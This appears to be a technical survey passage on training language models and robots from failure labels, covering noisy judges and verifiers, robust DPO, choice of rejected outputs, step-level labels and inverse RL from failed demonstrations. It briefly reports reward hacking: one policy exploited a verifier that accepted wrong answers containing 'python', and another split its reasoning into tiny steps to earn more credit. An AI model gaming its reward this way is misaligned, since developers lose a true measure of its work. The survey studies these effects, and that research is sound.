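| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as failures | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |

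Only 45 of the 140 outputs that the judge flagged, or 32%, are actually bad. Of the 860 that it passed, 99.4% are good. A developer who trained against the flagged outputs would mostly be training against good ones.

Rechecking the 140 flagged outputs takes much less work than rechecking all 1,000. If a second judge were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, it would confirm about 40 of the bad outputs and 10 of the good ones, so about 81% of the twice-flagged outputs would be real failures. But two language models may make the same mistakes, in which case the second judge helps less. The developer could also use harder prompts so that more outputs are bad. If half were bad, 90% of the first judge's flags would be correct.

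By the same arithmetic, a verifier's failure labels become less reliable as the policy improves. With the checker that rejects 10.4% of correct answers and all wrong ones, about 20% of the rejected answers are correct if the policy gets 70% of the problems right, rising to 48% if it gets 90% right. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based verifier had marked wrong in one large maths dataset were correct.

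### Correcting for known error rates

Labelling errors also reduce what each verdict reveals. A verdict on the earlier answer that lacked only a citation gave 1 bit of information. If 20% of verdicts are wrong, a rejection raises the probability that the rater requires citations from 50% to only 80%. The average information falls to

1 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.28 bits.

A developer would need at least four such verdicts to learn as much as from one reliable verdict.

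If the developer knows the error rate, they can adjust the training loss to allow for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded preference has the same probability ε, below one half, of pointing the wrong way. Let L(a, b) be the usual loss when the data record a as preferred and b as rejected. They replace it with

[(1 − ε) L(a, b) − ε L(b, a)] / (1 − 2ε).

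The subtracted term cancels the average effect of the reversed labels. Suppose a is the better answer and the model scores it one point higher, so L(a, b) is 0.31 and L(b, a) is 1.31. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is wrong. The label is right 80% of the time, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which equals the ordinary loss when every label is right.

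The correction works for both DPO and reward models. It removes the bias but not the noise, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, where ε is the error rate. This factor is about 2.8 at an error rate of 20% and 25 at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. A sentiment classifier gave the outputs an average score of 0.88 after ordinary DPO and 0.99 after the corrected version, which matched training on clean data. The correction helped less on harder tasks. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that the correction slowed the decline in performance but did not stop it.

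### Wrong guesses and systematic errors

In practice nobody knows ε exactly. Suppose that without labelling errors every rater would prefer a, that the true error rate is ε, and that the developer uses a guess g. The corrected loss then averages

[(1 − ε − g) L(a, b) + (ε − g) L(b, a)] / (1 − 2g).

If the true rate is 30% and the guess is 10%, the average is 0.75 L(a, b) + 0.25 L(b, a), so training proceeds as if 25% of the labels were still wrong. If the true rate is 10% and the guess is 30%, the average is 1.5 L(a, b) − 0.5 L(b, a). The model can then lower its loss without limit by widening the gap between the two scores, so it becomes more and more confident.

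A developer can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of the labels. For maths problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes using a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, to estimate how often the checker rejects correct answers.

Knowing the exact error rate does not help if the errors are systematic. Suppose the worse answer is longer in 40% of pairs, and raters choose it in half of those pairs but make no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 20%, but a correction with ε = 0.2 makes the problem worse. In the pairs where the worse answer is longer, the labels are split evenly, and the correction does not change that. In the other pairs, where every label was right, the corrected loss becomes 1.33 L(a, b) − 0.33 L(b, a), which exaggerates the preference. These exaggerated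 preferences are for longer answers, and the evenly split labels do not offset them, so the model learns to favour length.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested Dr.DPO, another method designed for noisy labels, on label errors that depended on length. Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO once at least 20% of the labels were wrong.

Verifier errors also do less harm when they are random than when they are systematic. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the verdicts on a random 40% of the questions, and the policy reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% with correct verdicts. In another, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

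The base-rate problem also affects the search for individual wrong labels. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), two existing methods found nearly every reversed label, but only 18% to 37% of the labels they flagged were actually reversed. For the paper's own method, the figure was 83% to 94%, with settings tuned on data known to be clean. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, showed that a developer's observations during training are not, in general, enough to identify the wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Finding them requires a separate check of whether answers are correct.

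### Disagreement that is not error

The correction treats every minority label as a mistake, but people can also disagree because they want different things. The experts who agreed on 71.4% of pairs might all have been looking for the same qualities, with each making a mistake about 17% of the time. They would have agreed equally often if none had made a mistake but about 17% of them had preferred the less popular answer on each pair.

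Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, looked for good reasons to prefer rejected outputs. They took pairs from four datasets and asked nine language models to describe one user who would prefer the rejected answer and another who would prefer the accepted one. In one example, someone wants to take brownies to a cake sale. Most users prefer the simple, accepted answer, but a practical user might want the rejected one because it also explains how to pack the brownies.

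GPT-4o then checked whether each imagined user would prefer the intended answer. For the best openly available model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, it judged that they would 91% of the time, and only slightly less often for rejected answers than for accepted ones. Three doctoral students rated 80 of the descriptions. They found the users who preferred rejected answers about as plausible as the others, but thought fewer people were like them. In one dataset, the descriptions of these users often contained words such as "concise" and "to-the-point".

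Language models inferred these reasons, so the study does not show why the original raters chose as they did. The researchers also removed unsafe answers and unpopular forum replies beforehand. Their finding therefore applies to rejected outputs that are acceptable, not to errors such as fabricated citations.

Suppose 70% of users want a detailed answer, 30% want a short one, and nobody makes a labelling mistake. The Bradley-Terry model scores the detailed answer 0.85 points higher, which correctly predicts the 70% but doesn't identify which users prefer which answer. If the developer mistakes the minority's labels for noise and applies the correction with ε = 0.3, the weight on the minority's preference falls to exactly zero. The reward model would then learn that everybody wants the detailed answer.

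A developer can separate errors from differences in taste by showing the same pair to the same rater again later. Someone who misread an answer will probably correct the mistake, while someone who likes short answers will choose the short one again. The developer can then keep the label that reflects taste and record whose preference it is. Balepur and colleagues did something similar by adding descriptions of users to the training data. Eight people wrote descriptions of their own needs and found that the resulting model met those needs better than one trained with ordinary DPO.

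## Choosing informative failures and locating the fault

Even a correct failure label usually doesn't identify what was wrong with the output. Near misses are the most informative failures, so developers can learn more from each rejection by selecting outputs that are likely to have few faults. Or they can record the specific fault, such as a wrong step, a wrong word or an ignored instruction.

### Selecting rejected outputs by reward

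Developers who use DPO often build their pairs automatically. The model writes several responses to each prompt, usually about five, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that the trained models mostly failed to improve and sometimes got worse. This happened even though sampling more responses makes the best one better and the worst one worse, which gives a clearer contrast.

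To find out which responses make good pairs, the researchers sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores for each prompt were roughly normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They selected the lowest-scoring response, the highest-scoring one, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so training every model on every kind of pair produced 84 policies. The researchers compared these policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, using a win rate adjusted for length.

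The best policies came from pairs whose rejected response was near μ − 2σ and whose preferred response was at μ + 2σ or the maximum. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 percentage points more than pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave 34.6%.

In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie below μ − 2σ, so the rejected response that worked best was roughly the fifth-worst of 200. It is not certain why the very worst response was less useful. Training loss fell furthest on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a contrast that was too easy.

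They also tried a simpler rule, which takes the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected output and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the preferred one. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of five averages 1.2σ below the mean, so it is only a rough substitute for μ − 2σ. Even so, performance generally improved as the number of samples rose, though the improvement took many more samples. With 400 samples per prompt, the win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 49.1%, while other researchers had reported 48.2% for ordinary pairs built from five. The method also depends on a good reward model, because that model supplies every label.

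### Plausible wrong solutions

In mathematics, a developer can identify a wrong solution by checking the final answer, even when the solution looks correct. Most wrong solutions that a model happens to write are less convincing than that, so Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write wrong solutions that look right.

They first trained a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a reward that favored wrong answers. A properly formatted solution with a wrong answer earned 1 point, plus bonuses for a high score from the reward model and for reasoning that an AI judge found coherent. A solution with the right answer earned only the coherence bonus, and one that broke the format rules lost a point. Without those rules, the generator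 could have gotten a solution counted as wrong by leaving the answer out.

In one example, the reward model scored a generated wrong solution 3.34, a correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. Ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained logical errors. The generated ones more often relied on a false fact or a misremembered theorem within an otherwise coherent argument.

The team ran DPO on three models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, using the generated solutions as rejected outputs and each model's own correct solutions as preferred outputs. For comparison, they also ran DPO with ordinary wrong solutions as the rejected outputs, and with solutions from a generator that relied on an AI judge to assess quality. The table gives the mean score on seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in science.

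| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | Then DPO with judge-guided wrong solutions | Then DPO with plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

These means are higher than the averages printed in the paper because the paper divides the sum of seven scores by eight. The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03%, but the individual scores imply gains of only 0.3 to 0.6 points over reinforcement learning alone. On the larger Qwen model, most of the gain came from one science benchmark and one mathematics competition, and three of the seven scores fell. Ordinary wrong solutions lowered the mean for all three models, by as much as 4.4 points for the smallest.

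The comparison shares a weakness with Sencar and colleagues' dataset. The preferred solutions came from the model being trained and the rejected ones from the generator, so DPO could have separated them partly by style. The method also requires problems with known answers, a reward model, an AI judge and a full run of reinforcement learning before the main training starts, though one generator served all three models.

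### Hard negatives and Monte Carlo sampling

A rejected output that is hard for the model early in training may be easy later. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a fixed list of candidates for each prompt and, as training proceeds, use the current policy to pick out hard negatives, which are rejected outputs that the policy still scores highly.

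Hard negatives matter because DPO gives a pair more weight the higher the policy scores the rejected output relative to the preferred one. The size of the update is proportional to σ(r⁻ − r⁺), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the policy's implied scores for the preferred and rejected outputs. If the rejected output scores one point higher, this factor is 0.73. If it scores three points lower, the factor is 0.05, about a fifteenth as large.

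The implied score is β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], as before. Chen and colleagues compute it for every candidate and draw one with probability proportional to e raised to that score. If three candidates score 1, 0 and −1, the chances of drawing them are 67%, 24% and 9%. The candidates whose probability has grown by the largest factor since training began are therefore the most likely to be used as rejected outputs.

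Chen and colleagues justify choosing high-scoring rejected outputs with Monte Carlo estimation, which uses random samples to estimate a quantity that would take too much computation to calculate exactly. They rewrite preference training as fitting a probability model to good outputs. The gradient then includes an average over every possible output, weighted toward high-scoring ones. Rejected outputs serve as samples for estimating that average, so drawing mostly high-scoring ones gives a better estimate. With one rejected output per prompt, the method uses the ordinary DPO loss and differs only in how it chooses that output.

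The researchers tested the method on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses to each prompt. They used the top response as the preferred output and chose the rejected one from the other six. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a win rate of 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.7% when they chose the rejected output at random, and 63.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 60.3%. Always choosing the highest-scoring candidate did less well than sampling, which sometimes picks an easier candidate, and always choosing the lowest-scoring one gave the worst results.

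Scoring the candidates takes computing time, but less than generating new responses throughout training. Someone still has to collect several responses per prompt and identify the best. The alternative of pairing the preferred response with every candidate took four times as long to train and gave win rates of 34.2% and 59.6%.

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, use an external reward model to decide which rejected outputs are hard. They sample each output with probability proportional to e^(γr), where r is its score and γ rises from −5 to 5 during training. If three outputs score 1, 0 and −1, they draw the lowest-scoring one 99% of the time at the start and the highest-scoring one 99% of the time at the end. Training took 64.4 GPU hours, compared with 62.8 for ordinary pairs and 168.4 for a method that uses the full ranking.

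On HH-RLHF, the gap between the policy's implied scores for preferred and rejected outputs was 0.35 for the ordinary DPO policy and 2.72 for the new one. But a separate reward model gave the two policies' outputs almost identical scores, 0.431 and 0.430, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean better outputs. In a study with only 30 prompts, human raters gave the new policy 3.93 out of 5 and the ordinary DPO policy 3.82.

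### Correct outputs among the closest failures

Searching for failures that resemble good outputs also finds good outputs mislabelled as failures. For example, if a policy solves 700 of 1,000 problems, the earlier rule-based checker rejects the 300 wrong solutions and about 73 correct ones.

Now suppose the developer keeps only the rejected solutions that a reward model scores as plausible. If these include 90% of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones, the developer keeps about 66 correct solutions and 60 wrong ones, so more than half of the selected "failures" are correct.

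An experiment by Di and colleagues suggests that using correct solutions as rejected data can make a model worse. They removed the term that rewarded the generator for wrong answers, so it could also produce correct solutions, and used its output as rejected data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The mean benchmark score fell from 40.3 before DPO to 33.5. With the term in place, it rose to 42.3.

A developer can reduce the risk by rechecking the selected failures, preferably with a verifier that makes different mistakes. In the example, that means checking 126 solutions instead of 373. Strict format rules also help, because many wrong rejections come from how an answer is written.

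### How bad should a rejected output be?

Experiments on which rejected outputs to select appear to conflict. Xiao and colleagues got their best results with outputs far below average, while Di and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did better with outputs that were harder to tell from good ones.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, also found that larger differences between paired responses worked better. Their prompts contained several constraints, such as a word limit, and an AI judge decided whether each response met each one. They trained on three sets of 5,000 pairs. Models trained on pairs that differed in one constraint met 80.9% of the constraints in a test, compared with 82.9% for pairs that differed in two and 83.2% for pairs that differed in three or more.

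With perfect labels, a pair that differs in a single constraint should be the most informative. Huang and colleagues attribute their result to the judge's mistakes, since one wrong verdict is enough to reverse such a pair. Errors in reward scores also reverse pairs more often when the two responses are close in quality. If each score equals the response's true quality plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, two responses that truly differ by 1 point will appear in the wrong order 24% of the time, and two that differ by 4 points only 0.2%.

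The tasks also differ. Under a normal distribution, a chat response at μ + σ is better than 84% of what the model writes, so using it as a rejected output trains the model away from a good response, even if the label is correct. In contrast, a solution with a wrong final answer has failed, however good the rest of it looks.

These studies also measure closeness differently. Xiao and colleagues used a reward model, and Chen and colleagues used the policy. A confidently written answer with an invented citation could get a very low score from the reward model and still be highly probable under the policy. Such an output would be a good choice by both standards, because the label is reliable and the model has not yet learned to avoid it.

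A reasonable rule is to use rejected responses close to the preferred ones where a dependable check exists, and clearly different ones where the labels come from an imperfect judge. This fits the results so far, but a proper test would vary both the closeness of the pairs and the error rate of the labels. Pairs can also be too close. When Chen and colleagues swapped two tokens in each preferred response and always used the altered copy as the rejected one, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1.1%.

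### Labelling the first wrong step

Instead of looking for failures with few faults, a developer can find out where the fault lies. Consider this problem: a customer buys 12 pens at £3 each with a 25% discount, pays £4 for delivery and hands over £50. How much change is due? A model writes a solution in five steps:

1. The pens cost 12 × £3 = £36.
2. The discount is 25% of £36, which is £9.
3. The discounted price is £36 − £9 = £27.
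4. With delivery, the total is £27 + £4 = £33.
5. The change is £50 − £33 = £17.

Step 4 is wrong, since the total is £31 and the change is £19. If every step is equally likely to be right or wrong, there are 32 possible patterns of right and wrong steps. Labelling the whole solution as wrong rules out only the pattern in which every step is right, which gives 0.05 bits of information. Labelling step 4 as the first mistake leaves two patterns, because step 5 could be right or wrong, and gives 4 bits.

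In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a training method around this kind of label by modifying group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem and compares each with the group's average. Training raises a token's probability if its signal is positive and lowers it if the signal is negative.

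Suppose the model writes four solutions to the pen problem. One is correct, one is the solution above, and two go wrong at the first step. With whole-answer labels, the correct solution scores 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. Every step of the solution above receives 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

Liu and colleagues give partial credit, 0.5 in their experiments, to the steps before the first mistake. If the steps are equally long, the solution above has an average credit of 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3, and the group average is (1 + 0.3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.325. Each step's signal is its credit minus the group average.

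| Step | Calculation | Signal from a whole-answer label | Signal from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × £3 = £36 | −0.25 | +0.175 |
| 2 | 25% of £36 = £9 | −0.25 | +0.175 |
| 3 | £36 − £9 = £27 | −0.25 | +0.175 |
| 4 | £27 + £4 = £33 | −0.25 | −0.325 |
| 5 | £50 − £33 = £17 | −0.25 | −0.325 |

The whole-answer label discourages three correct steps along with the mistake. Step labels encourage those three and discourage the rest. They still penalise step 5, although its subtraction is correct, because it follows from a wrong total. (GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the signals but not their signs.)

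The difference is greatest on hard problems. If the correct solution had also gone wrong at the first step, all four whole-answer scores would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. With step labels, the first three steps would receive +0.425 and the last two −0.075. On easy problems, the group average can exceed 0.5, and then even the correct steps receive a negative signal. For models that already follow instructions well, Liu and colleagues recommend raising such signals to zero.

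Many failed solutions begin with correct steps that are worth keeping. In a sample of 3,000, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the steps. The team also sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. For 8 of them, all 32 attempts failed, but at least one new attempt succeeded when the model continued from the correct part of a failed one. Some of these successes may be due to the extra attempts alone, since the model made another 32 from each correct part.

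Step labels raised the average accuracy of three Qwen models on eight mathematics benchmarks, from 33.7% with ordinary GRPO to 35.4%, from 36.6% to 38.0%, and from 42.9% to 44.8%. How the training uses the labels matters, since another method that averaged the step scores into a single reward for the whole solution did worse than ordinary GRPO on all three models.

An existing reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than a person, scored each step, and the researchers treated the first score below 0.8 as the first mistake. Scoring increased running time by only about 10%, but the reward model's errors carry over into the labels. The policy also learned to exploit the labels by splitting its reasoning into many small steps, which put more text before the first mistake. The researchers reduced this by withholding credit from the last part of the correct section.

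A developer without a step-level reward model can estimate a step's quality by letting the model finish the solution several times from that point and counting the correct answers. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines this quality as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the solution so far. Eight continuations from each of five steps require 40 more endings. If the true probability is 0.8, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 0.14. The result also depends on the model's ability, because a correct step can be rated low if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

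### Written criticisms

Many outputs have no numbered steps, but a reader can still say what is wrong with them. For the problem about the pens, the criticism might be "27 plus 4 is 31, not 33". A training method then has to work out which words in the output the criticism refers to.

In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) locate the fault in a rejected output by comparing token probabilities. They give the model the prompt with the real criticism and calculate how probable each token of the rejected output is. Then they repeat the calculation with invented praise in place of the criticism. A token that is much more probable with the criticism is likely to be part of the fault.

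In one example, the output "a former American football player" was criticised for not being capitalised. The probability of the token "a" was 0.82 with the criticism and 0.03 with the praise. The probabilities of the other tokens differed far less. Training lowers the probability of the flagged tokens and raises that of the rest. When the researchers instead penalised every token of the criticised outputs, training failed to converge.

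Training on 1,317 outputs with criticisms raised the win rate of Llama-2-13B against an older OpenAI model from 1.9% to 61.1%. Much of this gain may come from ordinary imitation of the unflagged tokens, because Llama-2-13B had not learned to follow instructions. The win rate of the chat version, which had already learned to follow instructions, rose from 81.1% to 90.7%.

The team also compared the method with DPO on responses to the same 1,000 prompts. The version trained on criticisms beat DPO by 37.5 points for the base model and 23.0 for the chat model, but it had richer data. DPO did slightly better on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The dataset's existing comments mostly praised the responses and worked less well, so GPT-4 wrote new ones that focused on faults.

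Criticisms cost more than labels because a person or a strong model has to write one for each output. Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this cost by training Llama-2 as a judge that writes them. A judge trained on 3,000 examples helped little, while one trained on 5,000 improved the win rate by 4.2 points. These judges still made mistakes that could lead the method to penalise the wrong tokens. For example, after the researchers added harder examples to the training data, one judge rejected the answer 100 and said it should have been 100.

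### Reward models that rewrite the output

Ordinary preference pairs also contain some information about where a fault lies, since the preferred output shows what the rejected one might have looked like. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to rewrite outputs instead of scoring them. The model learns to turn a rejected output into the preferred one and to leave a preferred output unchanged.

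During reinforcement learning, the method compares each new output with the reward model's version. Tokens receive +1 until the two texts first differ. From there, a token receives −1 if the reward model would have written a different one and 0 if it would have written the same one. In the solution about the pens, an ideal reward model would reproduce the first three steps and write 31 where the solution has 33, so the first penalty would fall on the mistake.

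GPT-4 judged policies trained this way better than those trained with an ordinary reward model in 68% to 88% of comparisons, across two models and three tasks. The training also avoided some side effects. In dialogue summarisation, training with the rewriting model barely changed the length of the summaries, while an ordinary reward model made them noticeably longer.

The method needs no labels beyond the usual pairs, but its reward model has to generate text for every output. The positive scores were essential. With penalties alone, the two policies learned to write nothing in 68.5% and 86% of cases, because an empty output has no tokens to penalise.

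Comparing two answers to locate a fault can mislead, because answers to the same prompt usually differ in many ways unrelated to quality. If the preferred answer says "purchase" and the rejected one says "buy", the reward model may learn to replace a good word. A marked token is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a written criticism that identifies one.

### Reversing the constraints a response failed to meet

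When a prompt lists its requirements, a developer can check them one by one. But with many requirements, it is hard to find a response that meets them all, or a pair in which one response is better in every respect. Suppose a prompt has six requirements, A to F. One response meets A, B, C and D, and another meets D, E and F. The first meets more requirements, but using it as the preferred output would also teach the model to ignore E and F.

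Huang and colleagues solve this by replacing each constraint in the prompt that the preferred response failed to meet with its opposite, so "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". With E and F reversed, the first response meets all six constraints and the second meets only D. The gap grows from one constraint to five, so a single mistake by the judge is less likely to change the order of the pair. The developer can then do the same for the second response to get another pair.

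Any response becomes perfect after reversal, so the method can use responses that would otherwise be difficult to pair. When the researchers sampled five responses per prompt, they found a pair in which the preferred response was at least as good on every constraint for only 63% of prompts. For prompts with at least five constraints, they found a perfect response only 23% of the time.

Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 67.1 and 69.2 on two tests of multi-turn instructions when trained with constraint reversal, and 62.5 and 66.7 with ordinary DPO. Reversal also did better when both methods used the same number of pairs, so the extra pairs it produces from the same responses do not explain the difference.

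The method requires one AI verdict for every constraint on every response, plus a model to rewrite the prompts. Some constraints have no usable opposite, and the rewriting occasionally goes wrong. A developer would also have reason not to reverse a constraint such as "do not invent citations", since the new pair would train the model to invent them on request. Above all, the method applies only to requirements written in the prompt. If a user rejects an answer because of something they never asked for, there is no constraint to reverse.

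## Fitting a reward function to failed demonstrations

After labelling a set of failures, a developer needs to turn them into a reward function. Roboticists developed the first methods for this, using attempts at physical tasks instead of written outputs. Shiarlis and colleagues introduced the first full method, inverse reinforcement learning from failure (IRLF), in 2016. Earlier work used failures to decide what a robot should try next, without inferring a reward.

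### Searching near a failed attempt

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, considered a person who tries to show a robot a task and fails. The robot should avoid repeating the mistake, but the attempt is still a clue, because the person was trying to succeed. In *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), they had a robot choose movements from a doughnut-shaped probability distribution, with a hole at the demonstrated movement and a ring of likely alternatives around it. The ring was wider where the person's attempts varied more.

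After seeing two failed attempts, the robot needed an average of 4.2 tries to flip a foam block onto its end, compared with 5.2 for people, and 6.7 tries to launch a ball into a basket, compared with 3.5 for people. The doughnut method did less well when the robot had to set four parameters at once, where it generally did worse than a simple search around the person's last attempt. The results varied with whose failures the robot saw. With one person's, the doughnut method took 6,547 tries on average and the simple search took 335, but with another's, the doughnut method took 59 and the simple search 198. Grollman and Billard concluded that people improve as they practise, and that the robot needed feedback on whether its own attempts were getting better.

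In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard applied the same approach to ping-pong, where human failures led to faster learning than a random strategy. In *Leveraged Non-Stationary Gaussian Process Regression for Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Choi, Kim and colleagues also used successful demonstrations, with a model that stays close to good examples and away from bad ones. A reward function goes further than these methods because a robot can use it to plan in situations that no demonstration covered.

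### Matching the successes

IRLF extends an existing method, maximum causal entropy IRL, which learns only from successes. A designer first chooses features of the robot's situation, such as whether it is in the same place as an obstacle. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_Kφ_K(s, a).

Here s is the state, a is the action, φ_k is the value of feature k and w_k is its weight. The algorithm has to find the weights.

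The method compares feature expectations. The feature expectation μ_k is the average total of feature k over an episode. If a robot collides three times in one episode and once in another, its average for collisions is 2. The method requires the policy's feature expectations to equal those of the successful demonstrations. Many policies may satisfy this, so the method chooses the one with the highest causal entropy, which is the most random in its choice of actions.

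The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, computes the policy that follows from them, and adjusts the weights:

w_D ← w_D − α(μ_policy − μ_success).

The step size α is a small positive number. If the policy collides more often than the demonstrators did, the weight on collisions falls, and the next policy will collide less.

Matching successful demonstrations only makes sense if they are worth copying. Kim and colleagues tested a maximum-entropy method on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the best policy under the learned reward barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55. With their own method, which looks for rewards consistent with every demonstrator's known limits, the shortfall fell from 0.39 to 0.04.

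### Why distance from failures is hard to require

An obvious way to use failures is to require the policy's feature expectations to differ from those of the failed demonstrations by some minimum amount, and to make that amount as large as possible. The difference can go in either direction, so the permitted values form two separate regions. If the failures average 0.5 collisions and the minimum difference is 0.2, the policy may average at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. A mixture of two permitted policies may fall between these regions and be forbidden. Shiarlis and colleagues found that attempts to replace this requirement with linear ones quickly became complicated and hard to interpret.

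They also considered dropping the requirement and adding to the objective a weighted distance from the failures. The algorithm would then have to optimise the policy and the distance weights together, and recalculate the policy's feature expectations every time the policy changed.

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, studied a similar difficulty in a method that learns a policy from good and bad demonstrations. Their method minimises

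KL(d ‖ d_good) − α KL(d ‖ d_bad),

where d gives the share of time the policy spends on each combination of state and action, and d_good and d_bad do the same for the demonstrations. In this formula, α is the weight on avoiding the bad ones. Expanding the two divergences gives (1 − α) Σ d log d plus terms that are linear in d. The function d log d is convex, or bowl-shaped, so the whole objective is convex when α is at most 1. If α exceeds 1, the bowl turns upside down, and a search can get stuck in a poor solution. Avoiding failures is therefore manageable in this method as long as it counts for no more than imitating successes.

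### Two sets of weights

Shiarlis and colleagues made their own problem manageable by giving the distance a name, z_k = μ_policy − μ_failed for each feature k. They still require the policy to match the successes, and they maximise

H + Σ θ_k z_k − (λ/2) Σ θ_k².

H is the causal entropy, θ_k determines how much distance on feature k counts, and the last term keeps these values from growing too large. For a given z, the choice of θ no longer depends on the policy, and the solution is θ_k = z_k/λ. These values become a second set of reward weights:

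w_F = (μ_policy − μ_failed)/λ.

The robot's reward uses the sum w_D + w_F. In each round, the algorithm computes the policy for the current reward and measures its feature expectations from the starting points of both sets of demonstrations. It then takes a small step in w_D and recalculates w_F from the formula.

Suppose a feature averages 0.3 under the policy and 0.8 in the failed demonstrations. Its weight w_F is (0.3 − 0.8)/0.5 = −1.0 when λ = 0.5, and −0.05 when λ = 10. A negative weight discourages the feature, which is right if the feature measures collisions.

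But the feature could also be reaching the target. An untrained policy might reach it in 30% of episodes, while the failed demonstrators reached it in 80% by pushing past people. A weight of −1.0 would then teach the robot to avoid its target. If the successful demonstrators always reached it and the step size is 0.1, w_D rises by only 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07 in that round, far too little to offset the −1.0. With λ = 10, the penalty is only 0.05, less than the 0.07 increase, so the policy still moves in the right direction.

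This is a good reason to start with a large λ and lower it gradually. Once the policy reaches the target in 90% of episodes, w_F at λ = 0.5 is +0.2, and the failures no longer lower the reward for reaching it. Shiarlis and colleagues lower λ mainly for stability, because w_D changes in small steps while w_F can jump. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the schedule as finding good weights for the successes first and then for the failures.

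The schedule matters because the reformulated objective still does not specify the direction in which the policy should differ from the failures. Substituting θ_k = z_k/λ into the objective turns the two added terms into a bonus of z_k²/(2λ) for each feature. This bonus is a squared distance, which grows on both sides of the failures, so w_F pushes the policy further in whichever direction it already differs from them.

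If the policy initially differs from the failures in the same direction as the successes do, the method can identify which part of a failure was wrong. Suppose successful robots reach the target in 90% of episodes and collide in 10%, while failed ones reach it in 80% and collide in 90%. For a policy that matches the successes, w_F at λ = 0.5 is +0.2 for reaching the target and −1.6 for colliding. The weight is larger in magnitude for colliding, the feature that distinguishes the failures, even though the labels did not identify it.

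### Navigation and factory experiments

In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a target on a grid with a moving obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues wrote a good and a bad objective by hand. They generated successes by optimising the good objective and failures by optimising the bad one. They then ran the learned policies from new starting positions and scored them on both objectives. A policy should score high on the good objective and low on the bad one. The table compares IRLF with the original method, which used only the successes.

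| Scenario | Good objective | Bad objective | Result for IRLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle | Better on the good objective, similar on the bad one |
| Overlapping | Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle and reach the target | Better on the good objective, but it also earned points on the bad one by reaching the target |
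| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle | Better on both |

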